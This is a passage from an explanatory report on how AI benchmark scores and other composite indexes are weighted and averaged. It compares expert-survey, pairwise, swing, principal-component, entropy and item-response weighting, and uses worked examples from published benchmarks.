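Paruolo and colleagues prefer a slightly different measure, the main effect, which is the fraction of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if one dimension were held fixed. When the relationship is a straight line, the main effect is the squared correlation between the dimension and the total. It can't be negative, and it also works for curved relationships, which were common in their data. Its drawback is that main effects needn't sum to 1. For the dean's correlated scores, they are 0.23, 0.66 and 0.66.

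They then compared main effects with published weights in six indexes. They divided each dimension's weight by the largest weight, and its main effect by the main effect of the most heavily weighted dimension. An index's discrepancy is the largest gap between the two ratios for any dimension, and 0 would be a perfect match.

| Index | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 |
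| Index of African Governance | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 |

In the Sustainable Society Index, the two main dimensions, sustainable use of resources and a sustainable world, each had a weight of 2/7. Their main effects were 0.64 and 0.06, because some of the index's dimensions are negatively correlated and partly cancel out. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and income 1/3, yet their main effects were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.84. All four of its dimensions put countries in roughly the same order, so the weights were "little more than cosmetic".

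Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for the weights that would produce the intended importance when the relationships are linear, and showed that it has only one solution. They applied it to the five indexes that use a weighted average. In four of them, the solution included negative weights, which would penalise countries or universities for doing well. Only the Sustainable Society Index could match its stated importance with positive weights, and its two main dimensions would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41 instead of 2/7 each.

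A mismatch between a dimension's weight and its influence is a fault only if the weights are supposed to measure influence. If they are rates of exchange, which set how much of one score makes up for a loss in another, a dimension should have little influence when the models hardly differ on it. A buyer who cares a lot about honesty should choose on other grounds if every assistant is equally honest. Stretching the honesty scores until they separate the assistants would raise honesty's influence to match its weight, but it would make the choice worse. The critique applies most strongly to index makers who ask experts to divide 100 points among the dimensions by importance and then use the answers as multipliers.

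### Averaging over questions, tests or categories

The term "unweighted average" is ambiguous unless it's clear whether the average is over questions, tests or categories. Suppose an index has two coding tests, with 1,000 and 100 questions, and one safety test with 100. Averaging over all the questions gives safety a weight of 1/12, averaging over the three tests gives it 1/3, and averaging over the two categories gives it 1/2.

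An average over individual questions is a micro average. A macro average first computes a score for each group and then averages the groups equally. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, does this with C categories, where category c contains T_c tests:

score = (1/C) × sum over categories of [(1/T_c) × sum of the test scores in category c]

The stated purpose of averaging within each category and then across categories is to stop categories with more tests from dominating the score. Each test has a weight of 1/(C × T_c), where C is the number of categories and T_c is the number of tests in that test's category, so a test counts for less if its category has more tests.

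This choice can change which model ranks first on MMLU, once the standard test of general knowledge. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts test questions into six broad subject areas, found that more than half of MMLU's questions concern the humanities and social sciences. A model might score 85 in that area and 70 in each of the other five, while a rival scores 78 and 75. If exactly half the questions are in the humanities and social sciences, the first model wins the micro average by 77.5 to 76.5. In a macro average over the six areas, the weight of the humanities and social sciences falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and the rival wins by 75.5 to 72.5. In the Korean version of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on it than on the English version may be weaker in Korean, or it may only be weaker in those subjects.

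Switching between micro and macro averages usually changes the top of a ranking very little. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and its micro and macro rankings had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical order. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models find things in images of the Earth's surface, averaged scores both by query and by category. The two rankings shared all ten leading models for two of its three kinds of query, and nine of the ten for the third.

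*TasteBench* (2026) found a larger effect. It tests how well models predict the sensory qualities of foods by comparing products in pairs, within 24 categories of 5 to 18 products. A category of 18 products can supply up to 153 pairs and a category of 5 only 10, so a micro average over pairs can give one category 15 times the weight of another. The same model came first with or without this weighting, but the rank correlation across 12 models was only 0.881, which is consistent with a typical model moving between one and two places.

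All three benchmarks cover a single field, where a model that does well in one category will probably do well in the others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested a wider mix, running 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on about 33,000 English and 22,000 Korean questions from 54 existing benchmarks. The researchers then built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and matched to the subject mix of each of two popular evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times.

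Across the four mixes, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. In just over half the comparisons between two mixes, the model's ranks differed by a statistically significant amount. With 100 repetitions, quite small shifts can be significant, and the researchers say that the broad order of the models can survive such changes. The mix can also affect which model to choose. When the researchers built an English test set for a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B replaced the larger Qwen3-Next-80B as the leader. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy in English was within five points, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points in the average subject.

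Even in a macro average, the weights depend on how someone divides the benchmark into categories. If an index weights coding, knowledge and safety equally, each has 1/3. Splitting coding into web programming and systems programming makes four categories with 1/4 each, which raises coding's total weight from 1/3 to 1/2. Splitting a category leaves the weighting unchanged only if the new categories share its old weight.

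*FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on long financial tasks, checked its own scoring for this problem. Its overall score is the unweighted average of nine measures, six of which use a language model as the judge. The judged measures therefore hold 67% of the weight, though nobody chose that share. Giving the judged and automatic measures half the weight each barely changed the ranking of the 13 models, and the top three stayed the same.

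Two tests whose scores are correlated may measure the same ability, which then gets the weight of both, even if the tests have different names and sit in different categories. Hugging Face's revised leaderboard averaged six tests equally, and two of them, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, were well correlated. Any ability that both measure therefore had up to a third of the total weight.

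Some index makers respond by giving correlated dimensions less weight, but a high correlation does not prove that two tests measure the same thing. The OECD handbook gives the example of an index of firms' readiness for online business. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet a firm can easily have one without the other. The handbook advises considering what the indicators measure as well as the statistics. Coding and mathematics scores often rise together too, but an adopter who needs both skills may have good reason to count both in full.

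## Weights set by judgement: index makers, experts and surveys

Index makers choose their published weights in ways that range from picking two round numbers to putting dozens of structured questions to a panel. More structure makes the answers easier to check. But in most of these procedures, people say how important each dimension is, while the weights in an average should reflect how much of one score they would give up for a gain in another.

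### The index maker decides

In the simplest procedure, the index makers choose the weights themselves, without respondents. *LAQUAL* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) rates the small applications, such as legal advisers and trip planners, that people build on language models and share in app stores. Each app gets a score from 1 to 5 for the content of its answers and another for its speed. Content has a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, because speed matters to users but generally has a lower "marginal utility".

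Marginal utility is the value of one more unit of something, so this argument is about how much speed a point of content is worth. It supports giving content more than half the weight, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would fit it just as well as 0.8 and 0.2. With 0.8 and 0.2, one point of content makes up for four points of speed, which is the whole speed scale, from under 10 tokens (word fragments) a second to 25 or more. A slow app that scores 4 for content and 1 for speed ties at 3.4 with a fast app that scores 3 and 5. The unweighted average would put the fast app ahead, 4 to 2.5.

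Wang and colleagues compared their automatic content scores with the ratings of 28 people and found rank correlations of 0.62 for legal apps and 0.60 for travel apps. They left speed out of the comparison, so the result supports the content scores but doesn't test the 0.8 weight.

Weights like these are easy to set, and it's clear who is responsible for them, but readers can't tell whether 0.8 is a considered view or just a round number. Publishing the trade-off it implies, one point of content for the entire range of speed, would make the weight much easier to disagree with.

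### Dividing 100 points

An index maker can set weights by asking several people to divide 100 points among the dimensions, then averaging the points each dimension receives and dividing by 100. If three colleagues give honesty 60, 50 and 40 points, its weight is 0.50. The task takes a few minutes and lets people show how much they value each dimension, as well as which they put first.

Dividing 100 points among the dimensions works badly for long lists. With 24 dimensions the average share is about four points, so moving a single point changes a typical weight by a quarter. The answers can also depend on how the index maker divides the list. Someone who would give coding 30 points might give web programming and systems programming 20 each if the form listed them separately. The method also doesn't check whether people accept the trade-offs their weights imply. Someone who gives honesty 50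 points and speed 25 has, in effect, agreed to trade one point on the honesty score for two on the speed score.

The choice of weights sometimes doesn't affect the ranking. Wang and colleagues had 12 people compare their system with an app store's own search on six measures, and weighted four of the measures at 15% each and two at 20% each. Their system scored higher on all six, so it would have won with any weights.

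### Ranking the dimensions

Ranking dimensions is easier than giving them numerical weights, and it suits long lists better. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build web applications. It uses 24 measures, grouped into nine "perspectives", and converts every measure to a z-score. The weights come from a survey of staff at an industrial partner, in which each person ranked the nine perspectives by importance, then the measures within each one.

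The survey drew 899 responses in three days. Liu and colleagues kept only the 141 that had taken more than two minutes. The filter was sensible, since nobody can rank nine perspectives and 24 measures carefully in less time, but it removed 84% of the responses.

They turned the ranks into weights with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each position. Their figures fit a scale of 8 points for first place, 7 for second and so on down to 0 for ninth. A perspective's weight is its share of all the points. Functional alignment (doing what the user asked for) got the largest weight, 13.8%, and visual quality got the smallest, 9.0%. With equal weights, each of the nine perspectives would get 11.1%.

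Liu and colleagues criticise benchmarks that weight everything equally, but they don't report their own ranking under equal weights. It can be calculated from their published scores by giving each of the nine perspectives a weight of 1/9 and keeping the weights within perspectives unchanged. GPT-5-High stays first and GLM-4.5 second, but the gap between them narrows from 0.0205 to 0.0105 standard deviations. MiniMax-M2, clearly third under the survey weights, becomes practically level with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The survey weights therefore made little difference to the top of the ranking, as expected when they are so close to equal.

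The rule for converting ranks into weights is also a choice. Under the Borda count, a respondent's favourite perspective gets 8 of their 36 points, or 22%, even if they care about nothing else. A common alternative is the rank-order centroid, which averages all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking. With two perspectives, the higher-ranked one could have any weight from 50% to 100%, so it gets 75%. With nine, the top one gets 31% and the last gets 1%. The same questionnaire could have produced much more unequal weights.

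### Comparing dimensions in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a respondent compares the dimensions in pairs and says how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, an adopter choosing between the two invented assistants might say that honesty is twice as important as helpfulness and five times as important as speed, and that helpfulness is three times as important as speed. These answers go on one side of a matrix's diagonal, and their reciprocals go on the other.

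| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Speed | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.1544 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.1447 | 0.31 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4055 | 0.11 |

Each dimension's weight is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in its row, divided by the sum of all three cube roots. (Saaty's method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three dimensions.) With these weights, assistant B beats A by about 82 to 73.

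Three answers are one more than the weights need, and the spare one makes a check possible. If honesty is twice as important as helpfulness, and helpfulness three times as important as speed, honesty should be six times as important as speed. The adopter said five. To measure the mismatch, multiply each number in the honesty row by the geometric mean for its column, add the results, and divide by honesty's own geometric mean:

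(1 × 2.1544 + 2 × 1.1447 + 5 × 0.4055) / 2.1544 ≈ 3.004

Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of dimensions. Dividing the excess over 3 by n − 1, or 2, gives the consistency index, here about 0.002. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three dimensions, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003, well below the usual limit of 0.10.

That limit is generous enough that the adopter could have given any whole number from 3 to 9 for honesty against speed and still passed, although honesty's weight would have ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. Passing also shows only that the answers agree with one another. Someone can answer with perfect consistency and still end up with weights they would reject if they saw the trade-offs those weights allow.

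The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Nine dimensions need 36, and the 24 measures in the web application benchmark would need 276 if respondents compared every pair directly.

Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, used this method for their Dependency Confidence Index, which helps programmers judge whether to rely on an open-source software library. Ten developers, all men aged 25 to 40, compared nine factors. Security received a weight of 0.277, source code quality 0.164, project health 0.140 and dependency management 0.096. Reputation received the lowest weight, 0.037. Albrecht and Reitmann call these weights provisional and the developers a convenience sample. They have not yet tested whether other weights would change the order of the libraries.

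Seven of the ten developers exceeded the 0.10 limit, one of them with a ratio of 0.34. Yet the group's combined matrix has a ratio of only about 0.01, calculated from the published figures. The individual contradictions mostly cancel out, so the group looks more coherent than any of its members. An index maker who reports only the combined ratio can therefore hide how inconsistent the individual judgements were.

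### More important over what range?

A panel can carefully divide points, rank or compare pairs and still answer the wrong question. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as a rate of exchange between two objectives and lists 12 mistakes people frequently make in setting one. By his definition, "security is more important than dependency management" is not a trade-off, because it mentions no amounts. Respondents have to imagine the amounts, and may be comparing a safe library with a hacked one while the index maker applies their answer to a completely different range.

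In the Dependency Confidence Index, ten developers gave security nearly three times the weight of dependency management. Dependency management is a yes-or-no measure, so a library without a recognised tool for it loses the full 0.096. Security is the average of two measures, one of which counts known vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code and gives a score of zero only at 27. Albrecht and Reitmann took the figure of 27 from research on software defects of all kinds, which are far more common than vulnerabilities. If the two security measures count equally, a library would need almost 19 known vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines to lose as much as it would for lacking a dependency management tool. It's hard to believe that any of the developers intended this.

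In the pilot study of popular Python libraries, security had the largest weight but no effect on the ranking, because every library got full marks for it. Dependency management had the strongest correlation with the total, at 0.76.

Swing weighting is meant to prevent this error by including the range of each score in the question. The two assistants score 60 and 90 for honesty, 75 and 90 for helpfulness, and 60 and 90 for speed. The index maker asks an adopter to imagine an assistant with the lower score on all three, then asks which score they would most like to raise to the higher value. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the adopter rates the others against it. Suppose the swing in honesty gets 100 points, the swing in speed 50, and the swing in helpfulness 25.

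Dividing by the total of 175 gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. These are for min-max scores. For the original scores, the index maker first divides each swing's points by its range:

- honesty: 100 / 30 = 3.33
- speed: 50 / 30 = 1.67
- helpfulness: 25 / 15 = 1.67

The ratio is 2 to 1 to 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the same ones that put assistant B first at the start.

Suppose the available assistants score between 88 and 90 for honesty, while the other ranges stay the same. If every point of honesty is worth the same to the adopter, the honesty swing is now worth about 7 points instead of 100, and its weight on min-max scores falls from 0.57 to 0.08. An adopter asked only which criterion is most important would still say honesty. The index maker would then keep the weight at 0.57, and the two-point difference in honesty would probably decide the ranking.

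Swing weighting takes more effort. The index maker must normalise the scores over the same range that respondents saw, and must ask them again, or at least recalculate, when new models widen that range. The method also assumes that half a swing is worth half as much as a full one, which may be false. Wagner, Lochmann and colleagues (2012), in *The Quamoco Product Quality Modelling and Assessment Approach*, point out that comments make a program easier to maintain only up to a point, after which more comments make it harder. They still used linear functions throughout their model of software quality, to keep it understandable.

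Quamoco's model has more than 200 factors, far too many for a full set of swing questions, so Wagner and colleagues used a shortcut. Teams of experts from industry and universities used the swing approach only to rank neighbouring factors, and Wagner and colleagues converted the ranks into weights with the rank-order centroid. For one pair, this gave 0.75 and 0.25. The weights would have been the same whether the experts thought the first swing was slightly more valuable or ten times more valuable, so the shortcut discards much of the information a swing question could have provided.

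The finished model ranked five open-source programs almost exactly as a group of nine Java experts had, with a correlation of 0.975. On five parts of a business system, its overall ranking correlated only 0.32 with one expert's. Both tests assessed the whole model, including its measurements, so they can't show whether the weights were right.

### Whose answers does the average contain?

Participants in the web application survey were told to answer as "a real end user", and Liu and colleagues say the result reflects real users' priorities, but all the respondents worked for or with one industrial partner. The table gives the weights in per cent for each job, with the number of respondents in brackets. The three alignment perspectives measure how closely an app follows the user's request.

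| Perspective | All (141) | Operations (39) | Developers (23) | Legal (22) | Data scientists (21) | Product managers (19) | Quality assurance (15) | Designers (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 12.0 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 |
| Visual quality | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 20.8 |
| Content quality | 12.1 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
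| Performance | 11.5 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| Accessibility | 9.9 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| Maintainability | 9.6 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Functional alignment | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Visual alignment | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| Content alignment | 12.5 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 9.7 |

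Every respondent counts once, so operations staff have 28% of the say and designers 1.4%. Operations staff have about twenty times as much influence as designers on a ranking of web applications because more of them filled in the form and spent over two minutes on it, not because anyone chose that ratio.

GPT-5-High stays first whichever group's weights are applied to the published scores, but GPT-5-Codex-High rises from ninth of 14 to third under the designers' weights. It scores well on appearance but terribly on maintainability, largely because it writes few code comments, and the designers gave maintainability little weight. This calculation changes only the weights of the nine perspectives, not those of the measures within them. Two people are far too few to represent designers in general, but a design studio that relied on the overall ranking could easily overlook a model that suits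 it.

The average also hides how much individuals disagree. Each respondent had to put the nine perspectives in order, so each person's own weights run from 0 to 22%. The averages run only from 9.0% to 13.8%, which is possible only because people chose very different orders. The form did not let anyone say that all nine mattered about equally, though a reader who sees only the final weights could conclude that the staff thought so.

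The ten developers behind the Dependency Confidence Index disagreed just as sharply. One developer's answers gave security a weight of 0.04 and documentation 0.38, while another's gave security 0.43 and documentation 0.02. The combined weights, 0.277 for security and 0.092 for documentation, match neither developer's.

Liu and colleagues and Albrecht and Reitmann deserve credit for publishing each group's weights separately, because the differences between groups would otherwise be hidden. The next step is to publish a ranking for each group. Averaging the weights does no harm if those rankings agree. If they differ, an index maker who publishes only the average has resolved a real disagreement according to how many people are in each group.

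### Different weights for different tasks, and minimum scores

An index maker can avoid some of this averaging by setting separate weights for each use. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) scores the documents that models produce for investment bankers from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, with different default weights for each of five task types. Evidence traceability, which measures whether a reader can find the source of each claim, has a weight of 0.30 when a model retrieves passages from documents, but 0.15 when it extracts the terms of a deal. Numerical consistency has a weight of 0.05 for retrieval and 0.25 for extraction.

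These weights are one practitioner's judgements, and Ahuja presents them as starting points. To improve on them, Ahuja suggests methods including pairwise comparison, which takes 21 questions for seven dimensions, and the best-worst method, in which experts compare each dimension only with the most and least important ones. Ahuja considers a third method the most rigorous: recording which documents real reviewers accept and estimating the weights from their decisions.

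Ahuja uses equal weights for the headline results, arguing that no plausible weights would close the large gap between the three leading models and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. This reasonably justifies ranking Llama last, but not the order of the leaders. On the retrieval task, equal weights put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 4.74 to 4.71. With the default retrieval weights, GPT-5.5 leads by 4.74 to 4.65, because it scored higher on traceability and on avoiding unsupported claims. Sonnet's lead under equal weights is a single point on one dimension of one of the five queries, and Sonnet itself was the judge. Ahuja also used three other models as judges, and acknowledges that the order of the leaders depends on which one does the scoring.

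For high-stakes work, Ahuja adds minimum scores. A model's output is ready for use only if its weighted total is at least 4.0 and no dimension scores below 3. A score of 0 or 1 on any dimension disqualifies it. These minimums prevent excellent sourcing, for example, from making up for a document that nobody can use.

The rule affects who passes the company profile writing task. With equal weights, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 4.00 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 4.05, so both reach the required total, but both fail because they score only 2.67 for decision usefulness. GPT-5.5 passes, with 4.48 overall and no score below 4. Under the default weights for this type of task, Opus would average 3.98 and miss the required total as well, but it would fail on usefulness under any weights.

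## Weights computed from data, and the case for equal weights

Index makers can also compute weights from the scores with a statistical formula instead of asking a panel. This avoids arguments about whether content should get a weight of 0.8 or 0.6, and it looks more objective. But each formula sets weights by some property of the data, such as spread or correlation, that an adopter may have no reason to care about.

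### Principal components favour what the dimensions share

Principal component analysis finds the weights that give the total the largest variance across models, with the sum of the squared weights held fixed. Without that limit, doubling every weight would always increase the variance. The index maker usually converts each dimension to z-scores first. Dimensions that rise and fall together get large weights because they reinforce one another in the total, while a dimension unrelated to the others gets a small weight.

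Suppose an index covers coding, maths and safety. Across many invented models, coding and maths have a correlation of 0.8, and safety has a correlation of only 0.1 with each. The weights of the first principal component are then in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.243. To check them, work out each dimension's covariance with the total, which has to be the same multiple of its weight every time:

- coding, and likewise maths: 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.243 = 1.824, or 1.824 × 1
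- safety: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.243 = 0.443, or 1.824 × 0.243

Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.446 for coding, 0.446 for maths and 0.108 for safety. The table applies them to two of the models, on a scale where each dimension has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Safety | Unweighted average | Principal component weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 40 | 53.3 | **57.8** |
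| B | 55 | 55 | 60 | **56.7** | 55.5 |

The calculation doesn't account for how much safety matters. Safety's weight is low only because safe models are not much better or worse than others at coding and maths, but a hospital's need for a safe model doesn't depend on whether safe models also write good code. Adding a third capability test that correlated with the others in the same way would cut safety's weight to 0.058. If safety's correlation with coding and maths were −0.1 instead of 0.1, its weight would be negative, and a model would lose points for being safe.

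Real AI scores have a strong shared component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to tests created since 2023, and the first component captured about half the variance. The twelve tests with the most weight in that component all had positive and fairly even weights, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. None of the twelve measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

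The second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, gave positive weights to several tests of computer use and office work and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places. GPT-5 was in the bottom five, although it was among the most capable models of the time. The component may describe a real difference in style, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

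### Spread, prediction and the best case

Entropy weights favour dimensions on which the models differ widely. For each dimension, the index maker divides every model's score by the sum of all the models' scores, which gives shares p₁ to pₘ for m models. The entropy of the shares is

e = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ) / ln m

and equals 1 when all the models have the same score. Each dimension's weight is proportional to 1 − e. If three models score 88, 89 and 90 for honesty and 30, 60 and 90 for speed, then 1 − e is about 0.00004 for honesty and 0.079 for speed. Speed gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

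A test on which every model ties already has no effect on the order in an ordinary average, which weakens the defence of this method, that such a test can't help anyone choose. The weights also depend on where the scale starts. If the index maker reports honesty as points above an older model's score of 87, the three scores become 1, 2 and 3, which give the same shares as the speed scores. Honesty's weight jumps to 0.5, though no model has changed. A test with few questions also tends to get more weight than a long one, because noise scatters its scores more.

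Regression finds the weights that make the total score best predict an outcome, such as reviewers' acceptance of a document, as in Ahuja's proposal. Unlike principal components and entropy, it uses evidence about what somebody wants, but the weights will also reflect what the reviewers overlook. If reviewers rarely check sources, the weights will make good sourcing seem unimportant.

Correlated dimensions make regression weights unstable. For two standardised dimensions, the first weight is

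(r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the dimensions' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The second weight swaps r₁ and r₂. Suppose traceability has a correlation of 0.5 with acceptance, accuracy has 0.4, and the two have 0.9 with each other. The weights are 0.74 for traceability and −0.26 for accuracy, so a more accurate document loses points. If both correlations with acceptance were 0.45, the weights would be 0.24 each. A sample of a few dozen documents could easily produce either result.

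"Benefit of the doubt" weighting, which the OECD handbook describes, gives every model its own weights. For each model, the index maker chooses the weights that maximize its total, provided that no model would score above 1 with the same weights. A developer has little reason to call this unfair, because no other weights would put its model closer to the best.

But a model gets a perfect score if it leads on any one dimension, however badly it does on the rest. The two invented assistants from the first section both score 1, A with all the weight on helpfulness and B with all of it on honesty. A balanced model can score lower than a specialist. If three models have scores of 90 and 30, 30 and 90, and 55 and 55 on two dimensions, the two specialists get 1 and the balanced model gets 0.92. Setting a minimum weight for each dimension prevents the most extreme cases, but someone has to choose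 the minimums.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, replaces chosen weights with a fitted statistical model of how hard each test is. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. An ordinary average wouldn't work because most AI models have scores on only some of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

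The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores fit the actual ones, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability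 of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Nobody picks a weight, but the fit implies some. Epoch AI describes the index as giving more weight to "the benchmarks that carry the most signal". In the least-squares version that Ho and colleagues used, an extra percentage point on a test raises the capability estimate in proportion to

slope × expected score × (1 − expected score)

For a model at 145.4, which should score 50% on both tests, a point on ARC-AGI therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML. A model at 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML, and for it a point on WeirdML counts about 3.4 times as much as one on ARC-AGI. This makes some sense, because a test that a model has nearly completed provides little more information about it. It also means that the relative weight of the two tests depends on the model.

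Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a new version of the ECI with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new version assumes that scores near 0% or 100% contain less noise. It can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on that step. They might, because under the formula, on a test with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% takes 11 more points of capability than one of 99%.

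There is good evidence that the index measures something useful. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual tests with enough data.

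The largest remaining judgement is which tests to include. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, and Ho and colleagues concede that their set probably leaned towards maths and reasoning. The set also leaves out tests with Elo ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The double counting described earlier is still possible, because splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

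Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates capability from only the maths tests or only the software tests, which shows how much the choice of tests matters. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software. An index with more software tests could have had a different leader. Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it planned to let users who disagree with its selection choose their own tests.

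Scores can also change after publication. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure. Epoch AI warns that new results for other models and tests can shift a model's score slightly even if its own data stay the same.

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, and a single capability number can't represent a quality that is unrelated to capability. None of the tests in Ho and colleagues' list measures refusal of harmful requests, and adding one would not necessarily help. If refusal were unrelated to the other scores, the new test's fitted slope would be close to zero and it would hardly affect the ranking. If more capable models refused less often, the slope still couldn't be negative, because the current version of the index allows only positive slopes. The index is meant to measure capability, so an adopter who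 cares about refusals needs a different measure.

### Correlation as a reason for unequal weights

Some index makers look at the correlations and then choose the weights themselves. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, built a chatbot that interviews students and staff about university life and chooses each question based on the quality of the last answer. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity. Combining these scores raises the same weighting problem as combining an AI model's benchmark scores. Tang and Shang reject equal weights because they "would overrepresent correlated features". In 467 earlier answers, the correlations among length, self-disclosure and emotion ranged from 0.52 to 0.86, while specificity's correlation with each of them was below 0.30.

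Tang and Shang chose weights of 0.20 for length, 0.20 for self-disclosure, 0.35 for emotion and 0.25 for specificity. The three correlated dimensions therefore hold 0.75 of the weight, the same as they would with equal weights. The stated reason explains part of the choice, since length and self-disclosure, the most strongly correlated pair, fall from 0.50 to 0.40 together. But the freed 0.10 all goes to emotion, which is also correlated with both, and none goes to specificity. Their other reasons explain this, since they consider emotion central to engagement and 88.7% of answers scored zero for specificity.

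Because so many answers score zero, specificity has much less influence than its weight suggests. The published correlations and spreads imply that it accounts for less than 6% of the variance in the total. These weights don't stop the three overlapping dimensions from dominating the independent one, if that was the aim.

They also hardly differ from equal weights in practice. If the four dimensions had equal spread, AURA's total would correlate at 0.99 with the unweighted average, based on the published correlations. The choice of weights is unimportant because of the same overlap between dimensions that Tang and Shang cite against equal weights.

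### When crude weights are good enough

The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general version of this in 1938, in *Weighting Systems for Linear Functions of Correlated Variables When There Is No Dependent Variable*. When dimensions are positively correlated, two different sets of positive weights tend to produce nearly the same totals, and the totals get closer as the number of dimensions grows.

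A simple case shows how this works. Suppose there are n standardised dimensions, and every pair has the same correlation, r. The correlation between a weighted total and the unweighted average is the square root of

[r + (1 − r)/n] / [r + (1 − r)S]

where S is the sum of the squared weights. S is 1/n for equal weights and rises towards 1 as the weight concentrates on one dimension. If r is close to 1, the terms containing n and S almost vanish, and the weights stop mattering.

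If one of five dimensions has half the weight and the other four have an eighth each, S is 0.3125. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI tests. With r at 0.73, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.98 with the unweighted average. That correlation falls to 0.80 when the dimensions are uncorrelated and to 0.48 when r is −0.2. By the same formula, principal components add little when all the tests measure capability. For the twelve tests with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component, the total weighted by that component has a correlation above 0.999 with the unweighted average.

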